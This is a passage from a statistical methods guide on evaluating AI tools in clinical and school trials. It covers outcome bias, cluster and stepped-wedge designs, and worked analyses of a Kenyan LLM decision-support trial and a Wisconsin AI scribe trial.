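*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that clinicians with an LLM assistant at Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by reviewers from the records. Abaluck and colleagues object that such a review mostly tests whether a record is consistent with itself, because reviewers can't see anything the clinician missed or left out. This could bias the results in either direction, since a fuller note also gives reviewers more to criticize. A later randomized trial at the same chain found better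 notes but no significant reduction in treatment failures (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

Billing data have the same weakness. UCSF reports that physicians who adopted AI scribes billed 5.8% more relative value units, the units American insurers use to price medical work. They may have provided more care, or their notes may have justified higher charges for the same care. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* suggests that doctors may previously have billed too little because their notes were incomplete. Better coding is a benefit, but it makes diagnoses hard to compare between arms and can distort adjustments for how ill patients were. If AI notes list more conditions, patients in the tool arm look sicker, so the same results look like better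 care. Researchers can avoid this by adjusting only for what was recorded before the trial.

Using another LLM to read outcomes from the notes can add to the problem. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) took 300 hospital records that predate LLMs and added to each a possible diagnosis that the record did not support. They then asked an LLM to summarize the patient's stay. Their main model repeated the planted diagnosis in 25% of cases when it was related to the patient's illness and 16% when it was not. The usual measures of summary quality did not detect the change. A clinician reviewed 24 cases and considered only 14 of the planted diagnoses truly unsupported, of which the model had repeated seven. The insertions were artificial, so these rates don't apply directly to ordinary hospital records.

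### Collecting outcomes outside the tool

In blinded adjudication, experts judge outcomes without knowing which arm a patient was in. This guards against bias for or against AI, but the experts can sometimes guess the arm. In Kano, physicians who guessed identified the assisted plan 58% of the time, and they rated plans higher when they believed the LLM had helped. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the estimates. Blinding also doesn't remove differences between the two arms' notes, so adjudicators need information collected the same way in both arms.

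In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, research assistants who didn't know which arm patients were in telephoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Two physicians then judged each reported event from a standardized summary. Even with this method, follow-up can differ by arm. The researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the LLM arm and 29 in the control arm, which is not negligible when each arm had about 100 treatment failures.

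Independent tests work best when the tool has no influence on who takes them. In Kano, research staff offered laboratory tests to patients who met a fixed list of symptoms, whatever the health worker had planned. Testing only the patients whose health worker ordered a test would have let the LLM influence whose diseases were recorded. Schools can do the same with an exam that the vendor did not write and that pupils sit without the tool.

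### Putting sites on one scale

To combine results across sites, researchers should ideally use the same instrument everywhere, with the same timing and definitions. Sites that measure time from logs need to agree on when the clock stops if a doctor leaves a note open and walks away. Sites that use ratings need similar raters. When Abaluck and colleagues had both GPT-5 and physicians rate the Kano plans, GPT-5 found a risk of short-term harm in 96% of the unassisted plans, while the physicians found one in 52%. If one clinic used physicians as raters and another used GPT-5, the second would look far more dangerous even if the plans were equally safe.

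The researchers also built a common scale that measures clinical mistakes in healthy time lost. Giving a child an unnecessary antibiotic counts as about 5 hours lost, and failing to treat a child's uncomplicated malaria counts as 11 weeks. Such a scale lets clinics with different kinds of patients report in one unit. Raters using the same scale can still disagree, as the academics and the on-site physicians did.

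Sites that already use different tests often report standardized effects, meaning the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Cochrane warns that this method assumes the standard deviations differ only because the scales do. When people at one site vary more than at another, the same gain gives different standardized effects. For example, if an AI tutor adds 6 points to the average score at two schools that take the same test, the standardized effect is smaller at the school where scores vary more.

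| School | Gain | Standard deviation | Standardized by own spread | Standardized by national spread of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective, pupils much alike | 6 points | 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Mixed ability | 6 points | 20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The tutor seems to work twice as well at the selective school when the effect is divided by each school's own standard deviation. Since both schools use the same test, the researchers should report the effect as 6 points. If the tests differed, they could divide the effect on each test by that test's standard deviation in a large outside population, as in the last column.

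An unreliable test also shrinks the standardized effect. If pupils' true ability has a standard deviation of 12 points and the test adds random error with a standard deviation of 9, the scores have a standard deviation of √(12² + 9²) = 15, and the standardized effect of a 6-point gain falls from 0.50 to 0.40. *Standardization and other approaches to meta-analyze differences in means* (2024) therefore recommends a standard deviation between people that is usually free of measurement error. It should come from the control arm or from before the trial, because a tool that mainly helps the weakest pupils narrows the spread of scores in the arm that uses it.

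Standardized effects are also hard to convert into units a buyer can use. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a pooled effect of AI scribes on documentation workload of −0.71 standard deviations across 14 studies that varied considerably. That would save each doctor about 21 minutes a day at a clinic where daily note-writing time has a standard deviation of 30 minutes, but only about 7 minutes where the standard deviation is 10 minutes.

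## Randomizing groups instead of individuals

After choosing the treatment and the outcome, planners have to choose what to randomize. The Khanmigo trial randomized whole grades, and a hospital group could randomize patients, clinicians or clinics. A group whose members all go into the same arm is a cluster. Randomizing clusters helps keep the tool away from the control arm, but the trial then needs more people, sometimes far more.

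Some tools have to be tested by randomizing groups because they act on a whole group. If software plans a teacher's lessons, every pupil in the class gets the plan. In healthcare, the usual reason to randomize groups is contamination, since a tool can influence the care of control patients even if nobody uses it on them. *Patient-specific computer-based decision support in primary healthcare* reports a trial of computer reminders in which the same 15 physicians treated patients in both arms. The physicians could have learned from the reminders and treated control patients the same way, which would have shrunk the measured effect. The researchers recommended that future trials randomize clinicians or sites.

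### What a cluster is worth

Patients of one clinician tend to have similar outcomes, because they share the clinician's habits and often a neighborhood. Each further patient therefore adds less information than a patient of someone else would. To see how much less, write the outcome of person i in cluster j as

Y = μ + u + e

Here μ is the overall mean, u is how far cluster j's mean is from μ, and e is how far person i is from the cluster's mean. If u has variance σ_b² and e has variance σ_w², the total variance is σ² = σ_b² + σ_w². The intracluster correlation, ρ = σ_b²/σ², is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters.

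Averaging over m people in one cluster shrinks the individual differences but leaves u untouched, since all m people share it. The variance of the cluster's mean is therefore

σ_b² + σ_w²/m = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For m unrelated people the variance would be σ²/m. The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect. The standard approach is to calculate the sample size for individual randomization and multiply it by this factor (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015, *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*).

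In the note-writing example from the first section, a trial needed about 280 clinicians to detect a saving of 10 minutes a day. If the trial randomizes clinics of 20 clinicians and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, and the trial needs about 546 clinicians in 28 clinics.

Adding people to a cluster eventually adds almost no information. With an intracluster correlation (ρ) of 0.05, even an enormous clinic provides no more information than 1/ρ = 20 independently randomized clinicians. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives a quick check of whether a trial has enough clusters. If individual randomization would need n people per arm, a cluster trial needs more than nρ clusters per arm, whatever their size.

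One example is a trial of breastfeeding support with 40 midwifery teams, 20 in each arm. Detecting a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50% would take 385 women per arm under individual randomization. If the intracluster correlation ρ is 0.005, 22 women per team are enough. If ρ is 0.07, the trial needs more than 385 × 0.07 ≈ 27 teams per arm, so 20 teams cannot detect that rise however many women they recruit.

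### Clusters of unequal size

The simple design effect assumes equal cluster sizes. Suppose ρ is 0.0056 and two clinicians see 90 patients each. Each group provides as much information as 60 independent patients, for a total of 120. If one clinician instead sees 170 patients and the other sees 10, the total falls to about 97, because each additional patient in a group adds less information than the one before.

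Planners can allow for this with the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of cluster sizes divided by their mean, m̄:

design effect = 1 + [(1 + CV²) × m̄ − 1] × ρ

Rutterford and colleagues recommend adjusting the sample size for unequal clusters when the coefficient of variation (CV) of cluster size exceeds 0.23. Cluster sizes often vary much more than that. *Cluster randomized trials utilizing primary care electronic health records* reports CVs of 0.53 and 0.56 for general practices in two trials. The adjustment formula slightly overestimates the sample size needed for most analyses of individual patients' data, because these analyses make better use of unequal clusters.

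### Sizing the Kenyan trial

The trial at Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic chain, randomized clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. Agweyu and colleagues assigned 52 officers in 16 clinics to work with AI Consult, an assistant built into the medical record system, and 51 to use the same record system without it. The assistant, which ran on GPT-4o, checked what the officer had entered and showed advice with a green, yellow or red signal, without being asked.

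The researchers planned to detect a halving of treatment failure within 14 days, from 2% of patients to 1%. Treatment failure covered a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, with probabilities P₁ and P₂ in the two arms, the number of patients per arm under individual randomization is

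n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂)] / (P₁ − P₂)²

The rest of the calculation takes three steps:

- With 2% and 1%, n is about 2,300 per arm.
- The researchers assumed a design effect of 1.5, which raises this to about 3,470 per arm, or 6,900 in all.
- They expected to lose 10% of patients, and dividing by 0.9 gives about 7,700.

They chose a target of 9,000 patients, or about 90 for each of 100 officers. The extra 1,300 patients would allow for differences in the number of patients per officer, up to a coefficient of variation of about 0.7.

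A design effect of 1.5 with 90 patients per officer implies ρ = 0.5/89, or about 0.0056. A ρ this small still matters when the outcome is rare. The variance of an outcome that occurs in 2% of patients is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. If 0.56% of that variance lies between officers, their true failure rates have a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point around the average of 2%.

The plan was sensitive to this guess. The table shows how many patients each officer would need to see, before allowing for losses, if the trial kept to 100 officers.

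| ρ | Standard deviation of officers' failure rates | Patients needed per officer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0056 | 1.0 points | 63 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 points | 86 |
| 0.02 | 2.0 points | more than 600 |
| 0.03 | 2.4 points | no number is enough |

The last two rows are probably too pessimistic, since officers would have to differ enormously for them to apply. But planners rarely know ρ well, and a trial with a fixed number of clusters can go from easily feasible to impossible as ρ varies within a plausible range.

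### What the trial found

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI arm (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control arm (2.0%). The researchers compared the odds of failure, which are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment didn't. After adjustment for officer and clinic, the ratio of the odds in the AI arm to those in the control arm was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. A ratio below 1 favors the AI arm, so the data are compatible with both a useful reduction in failures and a small increase.

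Agweyu and colleagues sized their trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which is a more important reason for its limited precision than the lower-than-expected failure rate they partly blame. The control arm's 2.0% failure rate matches the 2% in their sample-size calculation. By the same formula, detecting an odds ratio of 0.77 would take about 44,000 patients, or nearly 500 officers with 90 patients each.

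The assistant clearly improved the records. In 2,000 reviewed visits, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high in the AI arm for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. Reviewers judged all three from what the officer had written, so these ratings are weaker evidence of better care than the follow-up calls are. The researchers found no clear difference in antibiotic or malaria prescribing.

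Officers' response to the advice may help explain why better records did not clearly lead to fewer failures. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers followed it fully in only 20% of cases and not at all in 23%. The panel judged the officer's decision on whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72%.

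The researchers found no sign that the assistant was unsafe. Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's 27 hospitalizations and 6 deaths to it. But the trial was much too small to rule out rare harms. Simulations during the study suggested that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. The simple sample-size formula gives a similar figure of about 109,000 patients to distinguish a 0.4% rate from a 0.3% rate, before any allowance for clustering.

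### Why the raw rates and the odds ratio disagree

The AI arm had 1.5 more failures per 1,000 patients before adjustment, but the adjusted odds ratio favors the assistant, and the researchers' model estimates five fewer failures per 1,000.

A likely explanation is that the two arms had patients in different clinics. In an invented trial, an assistant lowers the failure rate at each of two clinics.

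| | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

The AI arm looks worse overall only because most of its patients attend the clinic where treatment fails more often. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the problem.

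The arms of the Kenyan trial were badly uneven across clinics. Agweyu and colleagues randomized officers in blocks of four, six or eight, and do not describe randomizing separately within each clinic. The Kawangware clinic had 329 patients in the AI arm and 24 in the control arm, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. Eight of the clinics had more AI patients than control patients, and together they supplied 70% of the AI arm but only 32% of the control arm.

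The uneven spread is a fact, but clinic differences are an inferred explanation for the disagreement. For those differences to account for all of it, the eight clinics would need an underlying failure rate about 2.6 times that of the others. That is possible but large, so something else probably contributed. The model also gives a patient less weight the more patients their officer has, so a few busy officers with many failures would affect the raw rates more than the odds ratio.

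The raw difference could also be due to chance. With a design effect of 1.5, its standard error is about 0.36 percentage points, more than twice the difference itself. The adjusted ratio is the better estimate because it comes largely from comparing officers in the same clinic, but neither figure is enough to establish whether the assistant prevents failures. Randomizing officers separately within each clinic would have prevented most of the imbalance.

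### Contamination and exclusions

A settings error in the record system briefly gave some control officers access to AI Consult. It affected 45 visits, about 1% of the control arm, which is too few to matter much. Officers in the two arms also worked in the same clinics and could discuss cases, although they saw patients in separate rooms. Such sharing would make the arms more alike, though a clinic network might want to measure it as an effect in its own right.

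Earlier exposure may have mattered more. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, had studied an almost identical tool in about 40,000 visits at the same network. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes an older version at the network that officers opened with a button. One of its prompts returned several paragraphs of feedback, sometimes with a "clinical pearl" meant to teach the officer. Some control officers had therefore probably learned from the AI before the trial began. If so, the trial estimates the effect of switching on the assistant for officers who may already know some of its advice, which could be smaller than the effect on officers who had never used it.

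The researchers also left many patients out after randomizing the officers. Of 10,591 eligible patients who consented, they analyzed 9,347. The largest groups they excluded were these:

- 570 patients saw an officer who had not joined the trial. This is the least worrying group, because those officers belonged to neither arm.
- 306 patients saw officers from both arms, so they had no clear arm.
- 254 patients saw several officers from the same arm. Their arm was clear, and only their cluster was in doubt.

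Patients who see more than one officer may be unusual, for instance because their cases are difficult. If the assistant changes how often an officer calls in a colleague, leaving these patients out can bias the comparison. The 254 split almost evenly, with 130 in the AI arm and 124 in the control arm, which is reassuring. The 306 are a greater concern because, if treatment failed for 10% of them, they would include about 30 failures, and the two arms differ by only 8.

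Cluster trials can also be biased because patients usually join after the researchers have assigned the clusters. If staff or patients know which clinicians have the tool, different kinds of patients may enroll in each arm. This is unlikely in the Kenyan trial, because patients consented before the consultation and did not know which arm their officer was in.

### Patients, officers or clinics

The researchers could have randomized individual patients or whole clinics. The table compares these options for detecting a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, using the researchers' assumptions.

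| Randomize | Patients needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | about 5,100 | Officers carry advice from AI patients to control patients |
| Officers | about 7,700 | Colleagues share advice, and some patients see both arms |
| Clinics | too few clinics if ρ is 0.0056 | Eight clinics per arm, which may differ by chance |

Randomizing patients requires a smaller sample than randomizing officers only if little of the assistant's effect leaks to control patients. If a share c leaks, the trial measures only 1 − c of the effect and needs 1/(1 − c)² times as many patients. That factor reaches 1.5, the design effect from randomizing officers, when c is about 18%. Even with a larger sample, the estimate would still be 18% too small. A leak of that size is plausible because officers read the advice themselves.

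Randomizing clinics would have stopped colleagues in different arms from sharing advice and kept most patients from being exposed to both arms. But there were only 16 clinics, or eight per arm, and the check that Hemming and colleagues propose would require more than 2,300 × 0.0056 = 13 per arm. With about 580 patients per clinic, the number the trial analyzed, the smallest fall it could have detected was from 2% to about 0.6%.

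Clinics may differ less from one another than officers do, which would lower ρ. But ρ would still have to be below about 0.0017, meaning the clinics' failure rates varied by no more than about 0.6 percentage points. If clinic differences explain the disagreement between the raw rates and the odds ratio, they are larger than that. Randomizing officers was a sensible choice for these 16 clinics, though a network with 100 clinics could reasonably randomize clinics instead.

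### When there are few clusters

Researchers who ignore clustering get standard errors that are too small. With a design effect of 1.5, a test meant to give a false positive 5% of the time gives one about 11% of the time. Randomizing the 16 clinics would have produced a design effect of about 4.3 at the same ρ, and the false positive rate would have been about a third.

Allowing for clustering is harder with few clusters, because researchers have only a handful from which to estimate how much clusters vary. A simple remedy is to reduce each cluster to one number, such as its failure rate, and compare the two arms with a t-test. The confidence interval then uses a multiplier larger than 1.96, which depends on the number of clusters minus two. It is 1.98 for 103 officers, 2.14 for 16 clinics and 2.78 for six.

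Many trials instead fit a model to individual patients' data that includes a term for each cluster. These models need corrections when there are few clusters, but methodologists disagree about how few. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* puts the threshold at roughly 30 clusters, while *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* reports simulations in which uncorrected models produced too many false alarms even with 70. The corrections in those simulations kept false alarms at the right rate throughout, so it seems safest to use them regardless of the number of clusters.

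Thompson, Leyrat and colleagues simulated trials with 8 to 30 clusters in *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome* (2022). For yes-or-no outcomes, they recommend a t-test on the clusters' log odds or a suitably corrected model. The t-test is slightly awkward for rare outcomes because log odds are undefined for a cluster with no failures, so researchers have to add half a failure and half a success to each cluster. An officer with 90 patients and a 2% failure rate would have no failures about one time in six.

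With eight clinics per arm, one arm can easily get most of the large or well-run ones by chance, and correct intervals do not fix that imbalance. Planners can reduce this risk by randomizing within groups of similar clinics, or by choosing at random from only the assignments that balance important characteristics. *Effect of enhancing audit and feedback on uptake of childhood pneumonia treatment* describes a trial that used such restricted randomization because it had only 12 hospitals.

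### The average patient and the average clinician

As with the two call centers in the first section, the average effect depends on whether researchers average over people or over groups. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, describe a fictional trial with three clusters of 10 people, where the treatment effect is 5, and three of 100, where it is 1. The average over people is 1.4, and the average over clusters is 3. The two averages agree if the effect does not vary with cluster size, but it often could. A clinician with many patients might have no time to read an assistant's advice, or might gain the most from it. For a program meant to change doctors' prescribing habits, Kahan and colleagues think the average over doctors may be of interest as well as the average over patients.

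When the effect depends on cluster size, the usual models estimate neither the average over patients nor the average over clusters. They weight a cluster of n people by n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], so larger clusters get more weight, but less than in proportion to their size. In the fictional trial with ρ = 0.05, the result would be about 2.2, and enrolling more clusters of the same kinds would not move it toward 1.4 or 3. Researchers can estimate the average over patients by weighting every patient equally and using standard errors that allow for clustering. For the average over clusters, they can weight each cluster's result equally.

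The choice of estimand can change a trial's conclusion. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* reanalyzes a real trial and gets odds ratios from 1.38 to 1.83, depending on the estimand. The confidence interval includes 1 for the lowest estimate but not for the highest.

Part of that range arises because the odds ratio for all patients together can differ from the odds ratio within each clinic, even when every clinic has the same one. Suppose 10% of patients in one clinic and 50% in another would have a bad outcome without a tool, and the tool halves the odds in both. If the clinics are the same size, the odds ratio is 0.50 within each clinic but 0.56 for all patients together. Thompson, Kahan and Copas (2026), in *Estimating Marginal Odds Ratios for Cluster Randomized Trials*, call the pooled figure marginal and the within-clinic figure cluster-specific. Differences in proportions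 don't have this problem. The problem hardly affects the Kenyan trial, because treatment failure is rare. If the odds ratio were 0.77 in each of two equally sized clinics with failure rates of 1% and 3%, the pooled ratio would still be 0.77.

Weighting is a more serious issue there. The odds ratio of 0.77 comes from the usual kind of model, so if the assistant's effect differs between busy and less busy officers, the figure describes neither the average patient nor the average officer. Kahan, Bretz and colleagues (2026), in *CRT-Estimands Framework*, now ask researchers to state which average they want and whether it is marginal or cluster-specific. The framework appeared in May 2026, less than two weeks before Nature Medicine accepted the Kenyan paper.

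## Staggered and stepped-wedge rollouts

The Kenyan trial kept half its clinical officers without the assistant until the end. Many organizations would refuse to do that with a tool they have already bought, and many can't train everybody at once, so they introduce it to a few clinics or people at a time. A stepped-wedge trial turns such a rollout into an experiment by randomizing when each cluster or person gets the tool. Everyone starts without it and has it by the end.

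### Groups and periods

Suppose the hospital group from the first section gives its note-writing assistant to twelve clinics, four at a time, and draws lots for the order.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (four clinics) | – | tool | tool | tool |
| Group 2 (four clinics) | – | – | tool | tool |
| Group 3 (four clinics) | – | – | – | tool |
| Share of clinics with the tool | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

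Researchers can compare clinics that have the assistant with clinics still waiting for it, and each clinic with its own earlier results. They have to track both calendar time, which is the date, and exposure time, which is the time since a given clinic first got the assistant. In period 4, group 1 is in its third period of use and group 3 in its first. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2024) point out in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* that the two coincide in a parallel trial, where everyone in the treatment arm starts on the same day.

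Most of the trouble comes from the pattern in the bottom row of the table. Suppose the assistant has no effect on writing time, but the hospital group is simplifying its note templates, so daily writing time in every clinic falls from 60 minutes in period 1 to 58, 56 and then 54. The six cells with the tool average 55.3 minutes and the six without it average 58.7. A researcher who compared the two would wrongly conclude that the assistant saves 3.3 minutes a day. Randomizing the order in which clinics get the tool doesn't prevent this, because later periods always contain more clinics with the tool.

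### The standard model

The usual remedy is a model that Hussey and Hughes introduced in 2007. It adds two terms to the cluster model of the previous section, Y = μ + u + e:

Y = μ + β_t + θX + u + e

- μ is the average outcome without the tool in period 1.
- β_t is the difference between period t and period 1 for everyone, with or without the tool. In the template example these period effects would be 0, −2, −4 and −6, and the estimated effect of the assistant would correctly be zero.
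- X is 1 if the clinic has the tool in that period and 0 if it doesn't, and θ is the effect of the tool.
- u and e are the differences between clinics and between people, as before.

The model has a single treatment effect, θ, so it assumes that the effect is constant from the first period of use. That may be reasonable for a surgical checklist, but people usually need some weeks to learn what an AI assistant is good at.

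### How a growing benefit can look like harm

In a simplified example, a trial follows two groups of clinics, A and B, for three periods. A gets the assistant in period 2 and B in period 3. The assistant saves 1 minute a day in a clinic's first period of use and 4 minutes a day in its second. Nothing else changes, and there is no random error.

| Minutes saved | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
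| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gap, A − B | 0 | 1 | 3 |

If researchers fit one constant effect, with a separate level for each group and each period, the least-squares estimate works out as

estimate = gap in period 2 − ½ × (gap in period 1 + gap in period 3)

which is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The assistant saves time in every clinic that has it, and the model reports that it costs half a minute a day.

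The error comes from period 3. Both groups have the assistant by then, so a model with one constant effect can't attribute the 3-minute gap to the tool. It treats part of the gap as a lasting difference between the groups and subtracts that part from the comparison in period 2. Since the gap in period 2 is the first-period effect, and the gap in period 3 is the second-period effect minus the first,

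estimate = 1.5 × (first-period effect) − 0.5 × (second-period effect)

Adding more clinics would make the −0.5 estimate more precise but would not correct it. A fading benefit produces the opposite error. If the assistant saved 4 minutes at first and 1 later, the model's estimate would be 5.5 minutes, more than the assistant ever saved.

Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, proved that with any number of groups, the constant-effect estimate is a weighted sum of the effects at each exposure time. The weights add up to 1, but some can be negative, and the weight on the longest exposure nearly always is.

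The size of the weights depends on φ, the share of the variance in a clinic's average for one period that comes from lasting differences between clinics. In the notation of the previous section, with n people measured per clinic in each period, φ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²/n). Fitting a separate level for each group, as above, corresponds to φ = 1.

| φ | Weight on first-period effect | Weight on second-period effect | Estimate when the true savings are 1, then 4 |
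|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The true average saving is 2.5 in every row. A small intracluster correlation gives little protection, because φ also rises with the number of people measured. With ρ = 0.05, φ is 0.34 when researchers measure 10 people per clinic in each period, and 0.72 when they measure 50.

### Modeling the effect by exposure time

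Kenny and colleagues replace the single θ with a separate effect for each exposure time, such as θ₁ for the first period of use and θ₂ for the second. Researchers can average these effects or report the last one as an estimate of the long-run effect. In the example, this model recovers the effects of 1 and 4 exactly, and their average is 2.5.

The estimate of the average effect is less precise than the constant-effect estimate. In the two-group example with φ = 1, its variance is 2.3 times as large, so the trial would need about 2.3 times as many clinics to reach the same precision. The long-run effect is even harder to estimate, because only the first group to start reaches the longest exposure.

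Two reanalyses show how much the constant-effect and exposure-time models can differ in real trials. One trial withdrew weekend health services from 12 Australian hospital wards. The constant-effect model estimated that patients stayed about 12% longer (interval 5% to 19%), and the exposure-time model estimated 26% (14% to 39%). A trial in Washington State tested treating the partners of people with sexually transmitted infections without first examining the partners. The constant-effect model gave an odds ratio for infection of 0.95, slightly in favor of the program, and the exposure-time model gave 1.17, slightly against it. Neither estimate could be distinguished from 1, so the trial doesn't show a real reversal of sign.

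Researchers who know that an effect levels off after, say, three periods can build that into the model and regain much of the lost precision, though the estimate will be biased if they are wrong. They can also keep collecting data for a period or two after the last group has started, which mainly helps with estimating the long-run effect. Simpler measures include lengthening the periods between steps and excluding data from the first weeks after each clinic starts. Kenny and colleagues recommend against using the constant-effect model as the main analysis unless knowledge of the treatment justifies it. It will seldom be justified for an AI assistant that people have to learn to use.

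### When the vendor updates the tool

A software update can raise a similar problem by making the tool's effect vary with calendar time. An update to the assistant itself does this because it changes outcomes only in clinics that have the assistant. If the update is to something every clinic uses, such as the medical record system, the period effects absorb it.

In a variant of the two-group example, the time the assistant saves changes only once, rising from 1 minute to 4 for everyone when the vendor releases a better model at the start of period 3. The table compares this variant with the original, where savings grow with experience.

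| Model | Savings grow with use: 1, then 4 | Update in period 3 raises savings from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One constant effect | −0.5 | 1 |
| One effect per calendar period | −0.5 for period 2, no estimate for period 3 | 1 for period 2, no estimate for period 3 |
| One effect per exposure period | 1, then 4 | 1, then 1 |

None of the three models detects the update. Every clinic has the assistant by period 3, so the models attribute the extra 3 minutes saved to the period effect, as if writing time had fallen generally.

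Lee and colleagues studied larger designs and found that the constant-effect model is fairly robust when the effect varies only by date, at least for the periods in which some clusters have not yet started the intervention. An exposure-time model can estimate an average effect with the wrong sign when the effect depends on the date, and a calendar-time model can do the same when the effect depends on how long a cluster has had the intervention.

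The effect of a commercial AI tool is likely to change both with time since adoption, as staff learn to use it, and with calendar time, as the vendor updates it. Researchers can let the effect depend on both, which is the most flexible of the four structures that Lyu and Wang (2026) describe in *Optimizing precision in stepped-wedge designs via machine learning and quadratic inference functions*. The number of effects to estimate then rises quickly. In the rollout to twelve clinics, researchers can estimate three effects by comparison with waiting clinics. There would be 2,556 effects in one of Lyu and Wang's examples, a training program for 5,537 Chicago police officers, each randomly assigned to one of 72 months.

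### The Wisconsin scribe trial

The best-known stepped-wedge trial of a generative AI tool tested Abridge, an ambient scribe like those in the UCLA trial, at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. NEJM AI published the results in 2025. The researchers randomized 66 clinicians (48 physicians, 13 physician assistants and 5 nurse practitioners) to three waves, which got access in week 1, 7 or 13 of the 24-week trial.

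| | Clinicians | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–12 | Weeks 13–18 | Weeks 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 22 | scribe | scribe | scribe | scribe |
| Wave 2 | 21 | – | scribe | scribe | scribe |
| Wave 3 | 23 | – | – | scribe | scribe |

In this trial, the researchers randomized individual clinicians rather than clusters, so the clinician takes the place of the cluster in the model. The clinics were in two states, as Consultant360's summary, *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, reports, but they all belong to one health system and count as a single site. The trial therefore can't estimate how much the scribe's effect varies between health systems.

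Everyone had the scribe from week 13, so the trial compares people with and without it only in the first 12 weeks. Its estimates for later weeks depend on the statistical model.

### Exhaustion and fulfillment

The trial's two main outcomes, both scored from 1 to 5, came from a survey that UW Health already used with its staff. One was professional fulfillment, and the other was a burnout score that combines work exhaustion with disengagement from other people.

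The scribe lowered the burnout score by 0.44 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62), from an average of 2.49 at the start. It raised fulfillment by 0.14 points (0.004 to 0.28). The interval for fulfillment just excludes zero, but the result did not meet the trial's threshold for significance. Afshar and Baumann explain in their slides, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, that they split the usual 5% risk of a false alarm between the two outcomes, so each needed a p-value below 0.025. Wolfe and Welsh (2026) report a p-value of 0.04 for fulfillment in their review, *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*.

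The slides also show that the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, and the share with high fulfillment rose from 25.8% to 41.5%. These figures are easier to picture than a 0.44-point change, but they appear to compare the same people before and after. If so, they include any general trend in morale over those months, which the model's estimates remove.

By chance, wave 3 began with more burnout, with an average score of 2.74 before the trial, compared with 2.36 in wave 1 and 2.33 in wave 2. Wave 3 also waited longest for the scribe, so a plain comparison of clinicians with and without it would have overstated its benefit. The clinician effects in the model remove most of this bias. If clinicians filled in the survey before the trial and at the end of each six-week period, a lasting gap of 0.38 between waves 1 and 3 would account for only about 0.04 of the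 0.44 points.

The main analysis assumed a constant treatment effect and included period effects and an effect for each clinician. With the same survey schedule and the planners' expected correlation of 0.65 between a clinician's answers at different times, the estimate would weight the effects in the first four periods of use by 1.03, 0.34, −0.19 and −0.19. If the true reduction in burnout had been 0.3 points in the first 12 weeks of use and 0.6 in the next 12, the estimate would have been about 0.19. If the benefit had faded instead, the estimate would have been too large. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found little variation in the effect over time, which makes the constant effect more credible, but with 66 clinicians they could have detected only large changes.

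Nobody was blinded, so clinicians waiting for a scribe they wanted may have rated their work more harshly than if no scribe had been on offer, which would exaggerate the benefit. This is a risk whenever the control group is a waiting list and the outcome is a survey about morale.

### Time on notes and the outliers

Clinicians spent 0.36 fewer hours a day on notes (about 22 minutes; interval 0.17 to 0.55 hours). Work outside working hours fell by 0.50 hours a day (interval 0.09 to 0.90).

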